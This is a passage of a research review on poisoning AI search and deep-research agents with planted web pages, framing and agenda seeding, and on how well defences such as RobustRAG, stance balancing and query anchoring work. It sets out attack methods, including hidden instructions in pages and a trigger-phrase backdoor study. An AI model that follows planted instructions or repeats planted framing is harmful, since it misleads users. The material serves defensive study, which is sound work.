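If an AI system writes a web page from planted sources and another system retrieves that page, the planted material now has a second source, one not known to be manipulated. Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, is the best-documented place where this could happen. It launched in October 2025 and had over a million articles by November, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). In that study, four language models rated the neutrality of articles about members of governments and judged more of Grokipedia's articles than Wikipedia's to be biased.

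xAI doesn't disclose how it produces the articles. *LLMpedia* (2026) gives reasons to think that Grok writes at least some of them from retrieved pages. One published article contained leftover text from the model's exchanges with its search tools, and others merged different people with the same name, as a system might after retrieving pages about each of them.

Other AI systems then cite the result. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes a report in The Verge on tests by the marketing data company Ahrefs. In those tests, ChatGPT referred to Grokipedia in more than 263,000 answers to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2%. Gizmodo reports that in the *Guardian*'s tests, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia only on obscure topics and not on those where it was known to be misleading. This pattern would be expected if Grokipedia fills data voids.

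There is evidence for each part of the loop, from web page to AI encyclopedia to AI answer, but no one has published a case of one planted frame completing it. In the FORGE experiments, framing came to look like fact within a single report, but the experiments ended before anyone put the report online.

Grokipedia's later history is evidence against lasting influence. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) describes a surge followed by a steep fall, first in Google's results and then in AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT. The drops were continuing in August. Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia* reports an 87% fall in AI Overviews, from about 1,000 estimated mentions a day on 10 January 2026 to 132 on 1 April. These figures come from a marketing firm and need some caution, since the same article says AI Overviews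 cited Grokipedia on 3 October, weeks before the site launched. Both articles report a decline, and having a million articles did not prevent it once Google ranked the site lower.

Wikipedia has tried to keep the loop out of its pages. In March 2026, its editors adopted a rule against text generated by language models in new or existing articles, according to Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026). The rule can't prevent an editor from restating a chatbot's answer in their own words.

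### Training data

Text that a model has learned stays in that model. The RT article that Llama 3.1 reproduced in DFRLab's test dated from January 2023, more than three years before DFRLab published the test. The model also completed a Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary, and gave the telephone numbers of companies whose press releases it had seen. Those numbers weren't fraudulent, but a planted one could remain in the model after its web page disappeared.

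This is the longest persistence on record for any of these places, but DFRLab tested a version of the model without the later training that turns it into a chatbot. A user who asks about Ukraine in ordinary words, without supplying the article's opening, may get a very different answer.

DFRLab argues that only a full and very expensive retraining can remove such material. It cites a 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model with 13 billion parameters. That experiment made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is far simpler than changing how they present a war. Developers also replace their models regularly, so persistence depends on whether the text enters the next training set as well. It can do so even after the original page has disappeared, because Common Crawl keeps old copies.

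What a model learned in training affects its answers even when it can search. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands had no supporting page. In their controlled tests, brand names changed the model's ranking of products with identical facts. But this effect appeared for companies the model already knew. In a second market, made up of small software vendors that the models barely knew, a brand held a stable position only if the search found evidence about it. A newly invented product or term would also depend on search results, and would probably disappear from answers when its pages did.

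Corrections can enter training data too. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, apparently the study by Wack and colleagues whose finding NPR described, tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected 81% of the fabrications and repeated 3%. For the other 16%, their answers left it unclear whether the story was true. The models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% of those without a fact-check.

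The models often echoed the wording of corrections published before their training ended, which suggests that the models had learned from those corrections. The study describes this part as exploratory. Fact-checkers also tend to choose prominent stories, which other journalists will also have covered, so the fact-checks may not account for all of the 17 points.

### Why a frame might outlast a false claim

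A planted frame can outlast a correction because the correction addresses a specific statement, and the frame can spread without that statement. Suppose a planted article blames lawn weeds on "weed debt", and a soil scientist writes that there is no such thing. An AI search system that encounters the term again can find her correction. But a gardening blogger who read the article has dropped the term and just tells people to treat weeds as a soil problem. A system that summarises the blog repeats the frame, but its answer contains nothing that matches the correction and doesn't cite the planted article.

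This argument is plausible, but it omits a disadvantage for the planter. While the frame depended on an invented term, it sat in a data void with no competing sources. In ordinary words, it has to compete with everything else people have written about lawns. Rewording could protect a frame from correction but also make it fade sooner.

There is some evidence that the content of answers lasts longer than their sources. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared the answers AI search gave when asked the same questions repeatedly, and found that the cited sources overlapped by only 34% to 42% on average from day to day. The brands named in the answers overlapped by 45% to 59% in the three marketing campaigns where the researchers could measure this. So an answer can keep recommending the same company while its citations change. But these figures track brand names rather than frames, and a popular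 brand may keep appearing because many independent pages mention it.

Other results suggest that planted opinions often fail to get into answers at all. The Fudan researchers put distinctive phrases and figures into their articles as markers they could recognise later. Once a system had begun to cite the opinion articles, it cited them in 18.8% of its answers, but only 3.5% of the answers contained a marker. For the invented concept, the rates were 62.9% and 32.2%. The markers prove where a passage came from, but the experiment would have missed any answer that adopted the articles' point of view without repeating their distinctive phrases or figures.

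The claim that frames outlast corrections is therefore an inference. To test it, researchers would have to plant frames on some topics and leave comparable topics alone. They would then remove every planted page and compare the stance and emphasis of the answers for months, through several model updates. The longest published follow-up after deletion lasted four days and counted citations and markers. Researchers would also have to leave misleading material on the live web long enough to have an effect, and other people could copy it before the experiment ended.

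## What does a slanted synthesis do to the people who read it?

A slanted answer does harm only if it changes what people believe or do. Someone who asks an AI search system whether raw milk is healthy might adopt its conclusion, check it, ignore it or forget it. The researchers who planted documents in AI systems measured only the answers. Evidence about how answers affect readers comes from separate studies, most of which used answers prepared by the researchers.

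### Do AI summaries change opinions?

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed twelve results, of which four described benefits, four harms and four were neutral. For 1,608 participants, the page also had an AI summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from the same twelve results under instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The other 396 participants saw only the results.

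Every fact in the summaries was already on the page, so they could influence people only by selecting and repeating some of those facts. The table shows how far opinions differed, on six-point scales, from those of the group without a summary. Positive numbers are shifts in favour of the product or practice. The figures in brackets are effect sizes (Cohen's d), the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of opinions within them.

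| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (0.27) |
| Intended behaviour | +0.15 (0.09) | −0.35 (0.21) |
| Policy views | +0.06 (0.04) | −0.34 (0.23) |

An effect size of 0.25 means the average person who saw a summary of benefits had a more favourable attitude than about 60% of the people who saw none. Psychologists would call this a small effect. The paper concludes that the summaries influenced all three outcomes, but the summaries of benefits had no statistically significant effect on intentions or policy views.

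The summary's position also mattered somewhat. A summary of harms lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more at the top of the page than in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

The experiment may overstate the effect of real AI answers, because few are as one-sided as the summaries it used. It may also understate the effect of contamination, because the search results below the summary were balanced, whereas planted pages could slant those too. Participants couldn't click on anything, and they gave their opinions straight after seeing the page, with no follow-up.

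By a rough calculation, an attacker might move the average reader's attitude by about 0.14 points. People who saw only benefits and people who saw only harms differed in attitude by 0.77 points. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on one-sided documents, the largest dose moved the average answer by about 0.35 on a two-unit scale, a little over a sixth of the distance between full opposition and full support. The calculation assumes that opinions shift in proportion to answers. Most readers would get the same answer as before, but a minority would get a different one and might change their minds noticeably.

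Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who were unfamiliar with the topic and on people who trust AI in general. The result for unfamiliar readers is worrying because planted material also gets into answers most easily on little-known subjects. But familiarity did not clearly change how summaries of harms affected attitudes, and participants rated their familiarity only after seeing the page.

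### How often do people open the sources?

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives the full analysis of Pew's browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked ordinary results less often when an AI Overview appeared. They clicked a source cited in the AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

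These differences remained when the researchers allowed for the length and form of the query and for individual habits. But they retrieved the results pages in April, so they couldn't be certain what each person had seen in March. They also counted clicks only on the first three sources.

A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen supports the view that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. The experiment included 1,000 users and lasted two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that, in this experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, and users were no more satisfied.

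Even before AI summaries existed, people often didn't open pages. In the Pew data, 85% of visits to search pages without an AI Overview ended without a click on a result. But those people still saw several titles and snippets instead of a single account.

### Do citations deserve the trust they create?

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how citations affect people's trust in AI answers. Their 4,927 participants, a representative sample of American adults, read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy the answers were. Participants trusted answers with reference links more than answers without them, and broken, invalid or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones.

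In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) got a slightly different result. Their 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants received citations taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Random citations raised it less than valid ones did.

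The two results are easier to reconcile given what participants could see. Ding and colleagues displayed each citation as a bare number, and the web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over it. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. For the other answers, they could not tell a random citation from a valid one. The lower trust in random citations therefore probably came from the few people who looked, and from doubts they carried over to later answers. Even they saw only the address, not the page itself.

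People also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. This could mean that checking reduces trust, or that people check when they are already suspicious.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery measured how well the citations in Google's AI Overviews support the text. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they sent 55,393 trending queries to Google and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and changed two.

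About 42% of the overviews had support for every claim. Some of the failures may not be Google's fault. The researchers couldn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%. Many of the failures on weather questions arose because the forecast had changed before the researchers fetched the page. An unsupported claim may still be true. Health answers did better than average, with support for 94.8% of claims.

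The quality of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so a reader who recognises a respected site among the citations still doesn't know whether it contains what the answer attributes to it.

Readers who check the citation for a planted claim will find the claim on the cited page. Citations therefore help readers catch claims the model invented much more than claims a sponsor invented.

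### When several sources agree

People tend to count the same evidence twice when it reaches them by two routes, which economists call correlation neglect. In the main experiment of *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) paid participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers produced independent estimates, which in one round were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best guess in that round was their average, 7.75.

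One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw the first computer's 12 and three reports of 10.5, 11 and 6. Each report was the average of that 12 and one other computer's number. Participants knew how the reports were calculated, so they could work out the other computers' numbers. For example, if 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number, the other number is 9. Someone who skipped this step and averaged the four visible numbers would get 9.88, because the 12 would be counted several times.

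The researchers describe each person's error with a number χ, where 0 means a correct estimate and 1 means taking the reports at face value. In the example,

estimate = 7.75 + χ × 2.13.

Enke and Zimmermann report a median χ of 0.68 in the group with the averaged reports, equivalent to an estimate of about 9.2, and a median χ of 0.05 in the other group. Higher pay hardly helped (0.65), but in a simpler version of the task the median fell to 0. In a later version of the paper, they add that most people have the skills to answer correctly but approach the problem wrongly, and that directing their attention to the shared source greatly changes their beliefs.

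Enke and Zimmermann also found this error outside number puzzles, when participants read two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth. In other experiments, people were as confident in a conclusion that rested on a single primary source as in one that rested on several, even when they had just said that independent sources are more believable.

People make a related mistake about evidence they never see. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) gave participants information selected by a known process. Some fully corrected for the selection, but many formed the beliefs they would have held if nothing were missing.

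Researchers have tested correlation neglect with AI only indirectly. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss a question with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant from the start. In another, one opposed and two agreed. In a third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other. On questions of fact, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant, with effect sizes between 0.68 and 1.06 relative to the condition in which agents changed sides gradually.

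Three agents running on one model are hardly independent sources, so the result looks like correlation neglect. However, three opponents also supply more arguments than one, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the extra arguments from the effect of the number of agents. Some participants became suspicious when the agents sounded scripted, and held their original view more firmly. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from panels of AI systems, likewise found that agreement within the panel strongly affected how much people relied on it.

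Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, tried to measure the bias directly in data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI assistant. In their model, someone who ignores the overlap between her knowledge and the assistant's can do worse with a more capable assistant, because she counts more evidence twice. But the overlap in the data was too small to tell how far people neglected it.

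None of these studies used an AI answer whose cited sources secretly shared an origin. Such an answer would probably make the error more likely. Enke and Zimmermann's participants knew exactly how the numbers were connected, but someone who reads that "several tests" found a weedkiller safe doesn't know there is a connection to account for.

### Corrected claims and late caveats

A false claim can keep influencing people who know it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2012) reviews the research on it. In the classic experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one corrects this, saying the cupboard was empty. Many readers remember the correction but still mention the paint when asked why there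 was so much smoke.

One explanation is that people build a story of what happened, and the correction removes part of the story without replacing it. Corrections do work better when they supply another cause, such as evidence of arson. No one seems to have tested the effect with AI search answers. If it carries over, someone who acts on a planted claim may keep reasoning from it even after the system starts giving a better answer. They may also never see that answer, since few people ask the same question twice.

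The order of an answer can also mislead readers. In NPR's test, Meta AI opened its answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France by attributing the false story to *Le Point*, and its warning appeared only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. Someone who stopped after the first few lines would have seen the false story credited to a respectable source and missed the warning.

Even readers who reached the warning learned only that official confirmation was missing, not that the story came from a fake video. Researchers who study corrections recommend replacing a false account with that kind of explanation. Morgan Wack, the University of Zurich researcher, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but he doubted that they make up for repeating the falsehood several times first.

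More prominent warnings have their own drawback. When Li and Aral coloured the passages in which the AI system had low confidence, readers trusted the answer less than an unmarked one, even when green highlighting showed high confidence in other passages. Readers seem to take any display of uncertainty as a reason to doubt the whole answer, which would put systems that display it at a disadvantage.

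### How worried should readers be?

People also make mistakes without an AI system, which is the best reason for calm. Chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories in NPR's test, and Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a teacher would be delighted if students did as well with an ordinary search engine. Chatbots also sometimes assess sources in a way that many users wouldn't. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts rather than audited data.

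AI Overviews don't clearly lead readers to less credible sites. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery scored sites for credibility from 0 to 1. The sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.62 for all links on the first page of results. But the first link scored 0.78, against 0.74 for the overviews on the same queries. Without the overview, readers would therefore find slightly more credible sites if they opened only the top result, but less credible ones if they opened links from the whole page. The scores covered only about half of the ordinary links and 60% of the cited pages.

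People may also rely on AI less than feared. In data Kong and colleagues analysed, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI system's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o would have done alone. Li and Aral found that participants trusted the same information less when it appeared as an AI answer than when it appeared as ordinary search results, though this was the only result whose significance changed in a further statistical check.

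However, people who distrust answers labelled as AI-generated may still be misled by the text. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, cites a systematic review that found AI-written health misinformation seems more credible than human-written misinformation. Trusting AI answers less in general also makes people ignore good answers as well as slanted ones.

AI search could broaden what people read. In a randomised experiment on the *Washington Post*'s website in late 2024, 10,922 of 37,561 readers saw an AI answer above their search results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the AI answers spread readers' collective attention more widely. But the system drew only on the newspaper's own articles, so outsiders could not plant material in it.

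There is less reason to worry about slanted answers when many reliable pages exist and the reader already knows something about the subject. There is more reason to worry when the subject is a new supplement or an obscure company, because the AI system and the reader both have little to compare with a planted page. Small effects can also matter when they all go in one direction, because a sponsor may only need to sway a few percent of buyers or voters. The largest gap in the evidence is whether the effects last long enough to change what people buy or how they vote.

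### What readers can do

Caulfield recommends asking the chatbot for a "second whack" at the question by telling it to look at the evidence and sources again and write a new summary. He says the second answer is usually better. He bases this on experience, not a trial, but it is plausible because the models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment detected misleading documents much better when checking was their only task.

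A second check can fail if the system only rereads the same manipulated pages. It should help more if the user asks for a new search, especially for evidence against the first answer.

Readers can also investigate a source by leaving its website, which researchers call lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched professional fact-checkers, historians and students evaluate unfamiliar sites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and judged it by its appearance and tone, while the fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to see what others had written about the organisation, and reached better conclusions in less time. Later classroom trials found that students can learn the technique. These studies concerned ordinary websites, and few users of AI search open a source at all, so it is unclear how many would make the effort.

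Lateral reading works well against a source like the Hanover Institute. Readers can learn little about it from the neutral reports on its own site, but a search for its name can lead to the *Guardian*'s investigation. Lateral reading works less well against a planted comment by an anonymous Reddit user, because nobody has written about that user. The reader can at least notice that the recommendation depends on a stranger's word.

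Readers can also check whether the sources share an origin, for example by looking for the same study, expert or press release behind each one. Enke and Zimmermann's results support doing so, since people's estimates improved greatly once they attended to the shared source. An AI system can help if the user asks it to trace each claim back to whoever first made it. Metales and colleagues' experiment with labelled reprints suggests that a capable model can use information about shared origins when it is available. But a sponsor who has every page rewritten and leaves out the original source removes the clues that readers and AI systems need.

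## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The company behind an AI search system can do more against planted material than its users can, because it controls which pages the model reads, how the model combines them and, in a research agent, what the agent searches for next. Researchers have tested defences at each of these points, but almost always on systems they built or adapted themselves. Their figures are better for comparing defences than for predicting how well they would work in ChatGPT or Gemini.

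### Leaving out pages that anyone can edit

The simplest defence against planted comments is to keep the agent from reading them. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, in Co-STORM, one of the three open agents they had attacked, and reran all 176 questions. Their attack works only if the agent reads a page that the public can write on.

The abstract says that blocking makes the reports worse, but the measured loss is small. The average quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, and a measure of how much the sources differ fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The agent read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search more to make up the difference.

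The defence may harm answers more than the results show, because Zhang and colleagues doubt that their measures capture the full effect. The quality score mostly reflects how well the model writes, and the other measure hardly distinguishes someone's first-hand experience from a company's web page. For a question about cancelling an internet contract, people who have tried it may be the best source. The test also covered only Co-STORM. OmniThink reads about six pages per question, so losing one or two could affect its answers more.

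Blocking public platforms does not keep out a manufacturer's own lawn advice site, or the false telephone numbers that fraudsters posted on government and university websites. Systems that score sources by reputation have a similar weakness. Luo and colleagues describe one, AuthRank, which calculates a site's authority from the links between sites. It works only if reputable sites are hard to contaminate, because a sentence added to a popular page benefits from that page's reputation.

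### Screening each page

A system could instead have a language model judge every page before using it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls in the three agents, or 7% to 11% if the system screened only public platforms. They give no figure for how much planted text it would catch. A small trained classifier would need less computation, but nobody has a collection of labelled planted comments to train it on, and it might discard honest advice just because it names a product.

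Filters that need less computing power look for odd text. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, helps detect older attacks that contain garbled text. But when Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones, the planted ones were slightly more predictable. A filter that removed unpredictable text would therefore tend to remove real people's comments and keep the advertising. Removing predictable text instead would hardly help, because even with the best of three such measures, a random planted snippet scored as more fluent than a random genuine one only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

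Checking the finished report is no easier. Reports that named the invented product had similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.89 out of 1 when compared with clean reports on the same questions. Clean reports on different questions from the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. This baseline makes the manipulation look harder to detect, because reports on different questions naturally differ. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a stricter test. Even so, a real system has no clean report to compare with, and one added recommendation changes little in a report of about 500 words.

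Detecting hidden instructions works well against the attack it was designed for. Luo and colleagues had a model check each new page for text that tries to command an AI system. It flagged every page with such an instruction and no honest pages, and the attacker's product no longer came first in any run. Against agenda seeding, in which the attacker's pages introduce an invented measurement, the detector flagged nothing. The attacker's product came first in 20% of runs with or without the detector, which increased each run's use of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) by about 69%.

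Fact-checking and instruction detection both miss material that is true but one-sided, because the first looks only for false statements in a page and the second only for commands. Five accurate pages in favour of a weedkiller would pass both checks, since the slant comes from the choice of pages, which neither check covers.

Some defences compare pages with each other by content. Yang and colleagues discuss TrustRAG, which groups documents by meaning and looks for outliers, and GRADA, which favours documents that resemble many others. One-sided documents are on topic, so they may not stand out. GRADA might even favour coordinated pages, because they resemble each other.

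### Answering from each page separately

Planted text can do less harm if the model never reads it alongside the other pages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, used this idea to build a defence called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups, has the model answer the question from each group separately, and combines the answers.

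RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately. If someone asks for the highest mountain and one of ten passages says it is Mount Fuji, the other nine can still lead to "Everest". RobustRAG then counts the keywords in the ten answers, each at most once per answer, so a passage that repeats "Fuji" a hundred times adds only one to the count. The model writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords without seeing the passages again. A second version adds up the model's probabilities for each next word across the passages. Because every probability lies between 0 and 1, one passage can shift the total only by a limited amount.

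These limits make it possible to prove that some answers are safe. In tests that mostly used one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues showed that 38% of answers on the RealtimeQA question set would stay correct whatever the planted passage contained, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. Attacks on the other questions may still fail, but there is no proof that they will. The defence cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. Without an attack, the defended system was 71% accurate, compared with 69% for an ordinary system.

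The main drawback is the extra computation. With ten groups, the model must generate ten answers plus a final one, which Yang and colleagues consider too much computation for live use. The models in the test, such as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, are also very old now.

A majority rule fails when planted passages outnumber the useful honest ones, even if most passages are honest. Suppose that of ten retrieved passages, three contain the right answer, three are harmless but irrelevant, and four are planted. The planted answer wins four votes to three. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and point out that a human with only those passages couldn't do better. They expect a search engine to keep most planted pages out of the top results, which is reasonable for a well-covered topic such as mountains but not for a data void.

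The rule also counts passages, not independent sources, so three reprints of one mistaken report will outvote two reporters who checked the story.

Following the majority can't protect the correct answer to a contested question, because there isn't one. If two pages support a proposal and two oppose it, a sponsor needs only one more page to create a majority. RobustRAG would then follow that majority, as it should on a factual question, such as one about mountains.

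Later work improves how such systems decide which documents to trust. *ReliabilityRAG* marks every pair of documents that contradict each other, then looks for the largest set without contradictions, favouring more reliable documents. The result is provably safe against a limited number of planted documents. Tan, Zheng and colleagues propose another method with such guarantees in *PRA-RAG*, partly because existing defences are unreliable when the model knows little about the subject.

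Looking for contradictions between pages does little to counter framing. Pages that frame a topic differently can all be true, so the method gives no grounds for dropping any of them, however many a sponsor publishes.

RobustRAG's guarantee also covers only a single round of retrieval, as Luo and colleagues note. In a research agent, one planted page can lead to a search that finds five more, so even if the first round returns few planted pages, the last round could return many.

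### Two for, two against and one neutral

Yang and colleagues designed their defence for contested questions. A small classifier labels each of the 20 best-ranked documents as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then passes on the two highest-ranked documents from each side and one neutral one. If a category has too few documents, the system searches further down the ranking, as far as place 50. If it still has fewer than five documents in total, it fills the gaps by rank. It also adds a prompt that warns the model about one-sided sources and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides.

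The table shows the stance scores for Claude Opus 4.8 with each part of the defence. A score of 0 means that supporting and opposing answers are equally common.

| Planted documents | Poisoning share | No defence | Prompt only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| Supporting | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
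| Opposing | 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Balancing had a much larger effect than the prompt, which had almost no effect against opposing documents. Even when prompted to consider both sides, a model still lacks any arguments that its five documents leave out. Combining the two also worked on four other models, though they still leaned slightly (+0.045 to +0.063) when given supporting documents.

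Choosing documents with varied content was less effective than balancing. Such documents can still all argue for the same side. Yang and colleagues compared balancing, without the prompt, to a standard method that picks documents whose content differs. When the planted documents were opposing ones, the standard method let slightly fewer of them through (0.90 per question, against 0.99 for balancing), but its answers still leaned to −0.148, compared with +0.038 for balancing.

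Balancing reduces the planted material but doesn't remove it. When supporting documents were planted, an average of 1.18 of the five documents that reached the model came from the attacker, down from 1.74. Only about two of the five argue in favour, so the attacker probably supplied more than half of those. A sponsor could therefore still choose which arguments represent its position, and the stance score wouldn't show it.

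The method adds little computing time. Classifying 20 documents took 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude needed to write an answer, and about one second on an ordinary processor. In tests without an attack, a grading model scored the answers' coverage of the arguments at 4.51 out of 5 with the defence and 4.00 without it. Its scores for accuracy and support from the sources hardly changed.

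The classifier's most common mistake is confusing support with opposition. In 23% to 30% of questions, it mislabelled at least one of the five documents. These errors made no clear difference to the results of the full method, but the classifier was trained on similar short texts about other topics, so ordinary web pages would probably be harder to label.

### When balance misleads

The main objection to a fixed quota is that it creates false balance on settled questions. Suppose a search for whether a vaccine causes a certain illness returns 50 pages, of which 46 say that it doesn't and four say that it does. The quota reserves two of the five places for the second group. With no neutral page available, the fifth place goes to the highest-ranked page left, probably one from the majority. The minority view then has 40% of the places, compared with 8% of the search results. In the simulation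 by Weatherall and colleagues, a journalist who always reported one result for each side slowed people's progress towards the truth.

The quota could also help an attacker. If few honest sources argue the losing side of a settled question, a sponsor who gets two pages into the top 50 would receive both places reserved for that side. Without the quota, those pages would not reach the model if they ranked 30th and 40th. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, because they studied only questions without a single accepted answer, and their collection contained almost equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents. Their results are good evidence for using the method on such questions, but don't justify using it for every search.

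A system that applied the quota only to contested questions would first have to recognise them. Counting the pages on each side is a poor test, because a sponsor can add pages. Yang and colleagues leave some of this judgement to the model, which they prompt to describe a disagreement if the question is "genuinely contested". But the model answers from five documents that the quota has already balanced, so almost any question will look contested.

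The model's knowledge from training would often be a better guide. Someone who publishes a few pages today can't change what a model has already learned about smoking and cancer. But this wouldn't work for a new drug or a recent event, and the model's view of what counts as settled may be biased. A company could also keep a list of settled questions based on the conclusions of scientific bodies, but it would have to decide which bodies to trust, and their conclusions sometimes change.

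Many questions are only partly settled. Whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription, one of the topics in Yang's test, depends partly on how often the pill causes harm and partly on how much people should be free to decide for themselves. Medical studies can answer the first part, and applying a quota to it could give a weak study the same space as a strong one. Showing both sides is reasonable for the second part. A system could split the question and balance only the part about values, but separating the two is often difficult and the approach still needs testing.

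### Keeping a research agent on the question

Planted pages can change what a deep-research agent looks for, so it can go wrong before it weighs any evidence. To counter this, Pan and colleagues use "root-query anchoring", which means reminding the agent of the user's original question both when it turns its findings into sub-questions and when it sums up what it has learned and proposes the next round of research.

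On ten questions, anchoring cut PRISM, the study's measure of how much of a report repeats planted claims, from 38.5% to 18.3%. Three other defences reduced it less, to 23.9% for retrieving more documents, 24.6% for rewording the text and 29.3% for filtering by perplexity. Anchoring also raised the reports' general quality score from 0.50 to 0.62, and it needs no retraining or extra classifier.

Part of the improvement may come from the new prompt's other instructions, which ask for sub-questions that cover different periods, places and mechanisms and that draw contrasts. An agent with these instructions might find more evidence from honest sources even without the reminder of the original question. Pan and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

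The defence also leaves the planted documents in the search results. In the nuclear fusion example, the share of contaminated sub-questions fell from 77% to 32%, but PRISM fell only from 48% to 27%. Pan and colleagues expect an attacker could do better by writing documents that stay close to the user's question.

Agenda seeding already does this. Luo and colleagues tested anchoring and three other defences against it on Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with the following results. Each percentage comes from 160 runs.

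| Defence | Attacker's product first, under attack | Best product first, under attack | Best product first, no attack | Tokens per run, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 10,400 |
| Instruction detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% | 17,600 |
| Root-query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% | 10,500 |

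With anchoring, the agent searched for the invented measurement in 54% of runs, down from 76%, but the attacker's product came first as often as before. One reason is that the attacker's pages often turned up in the first general search, before there was any follow-up search to restrict.

The other reason is that a search for the invented measurement looks like good research. In the fusion example, the agent drifted from the state of an industry to one obscure technology, but someone who wants the best portable power station may well want to know how it copes with sudden loads. Searches for the measurement were somewhat less similar to the original question than ordinary follow-up searches (a median similarity of 0.42 against 0.60), but the two groups overlapped widely. The cut-off removed only 39% of the searches for the measurement, along with 9% of the ordinary ones. A stricter cut-off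 would have blocked more legitimate searches.

Luo and colleagues tested a variant of Pan and colleagues' defence. The variant deletes searches that differ too much from the user's question, while the original reminds the agent of the question and lets it choose. The original might do somewhat better, but it can't keep out pages returned by the first search.

An agent could avoid the problem by fixing its whole plan before reading anything. Security researchers use this approach to stop web pages from making agents send emails or change files. It would be a serious drawback for research, because an agent with a fixed plan can't follow up a surprising discovery.

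### Asking who introduced an idea

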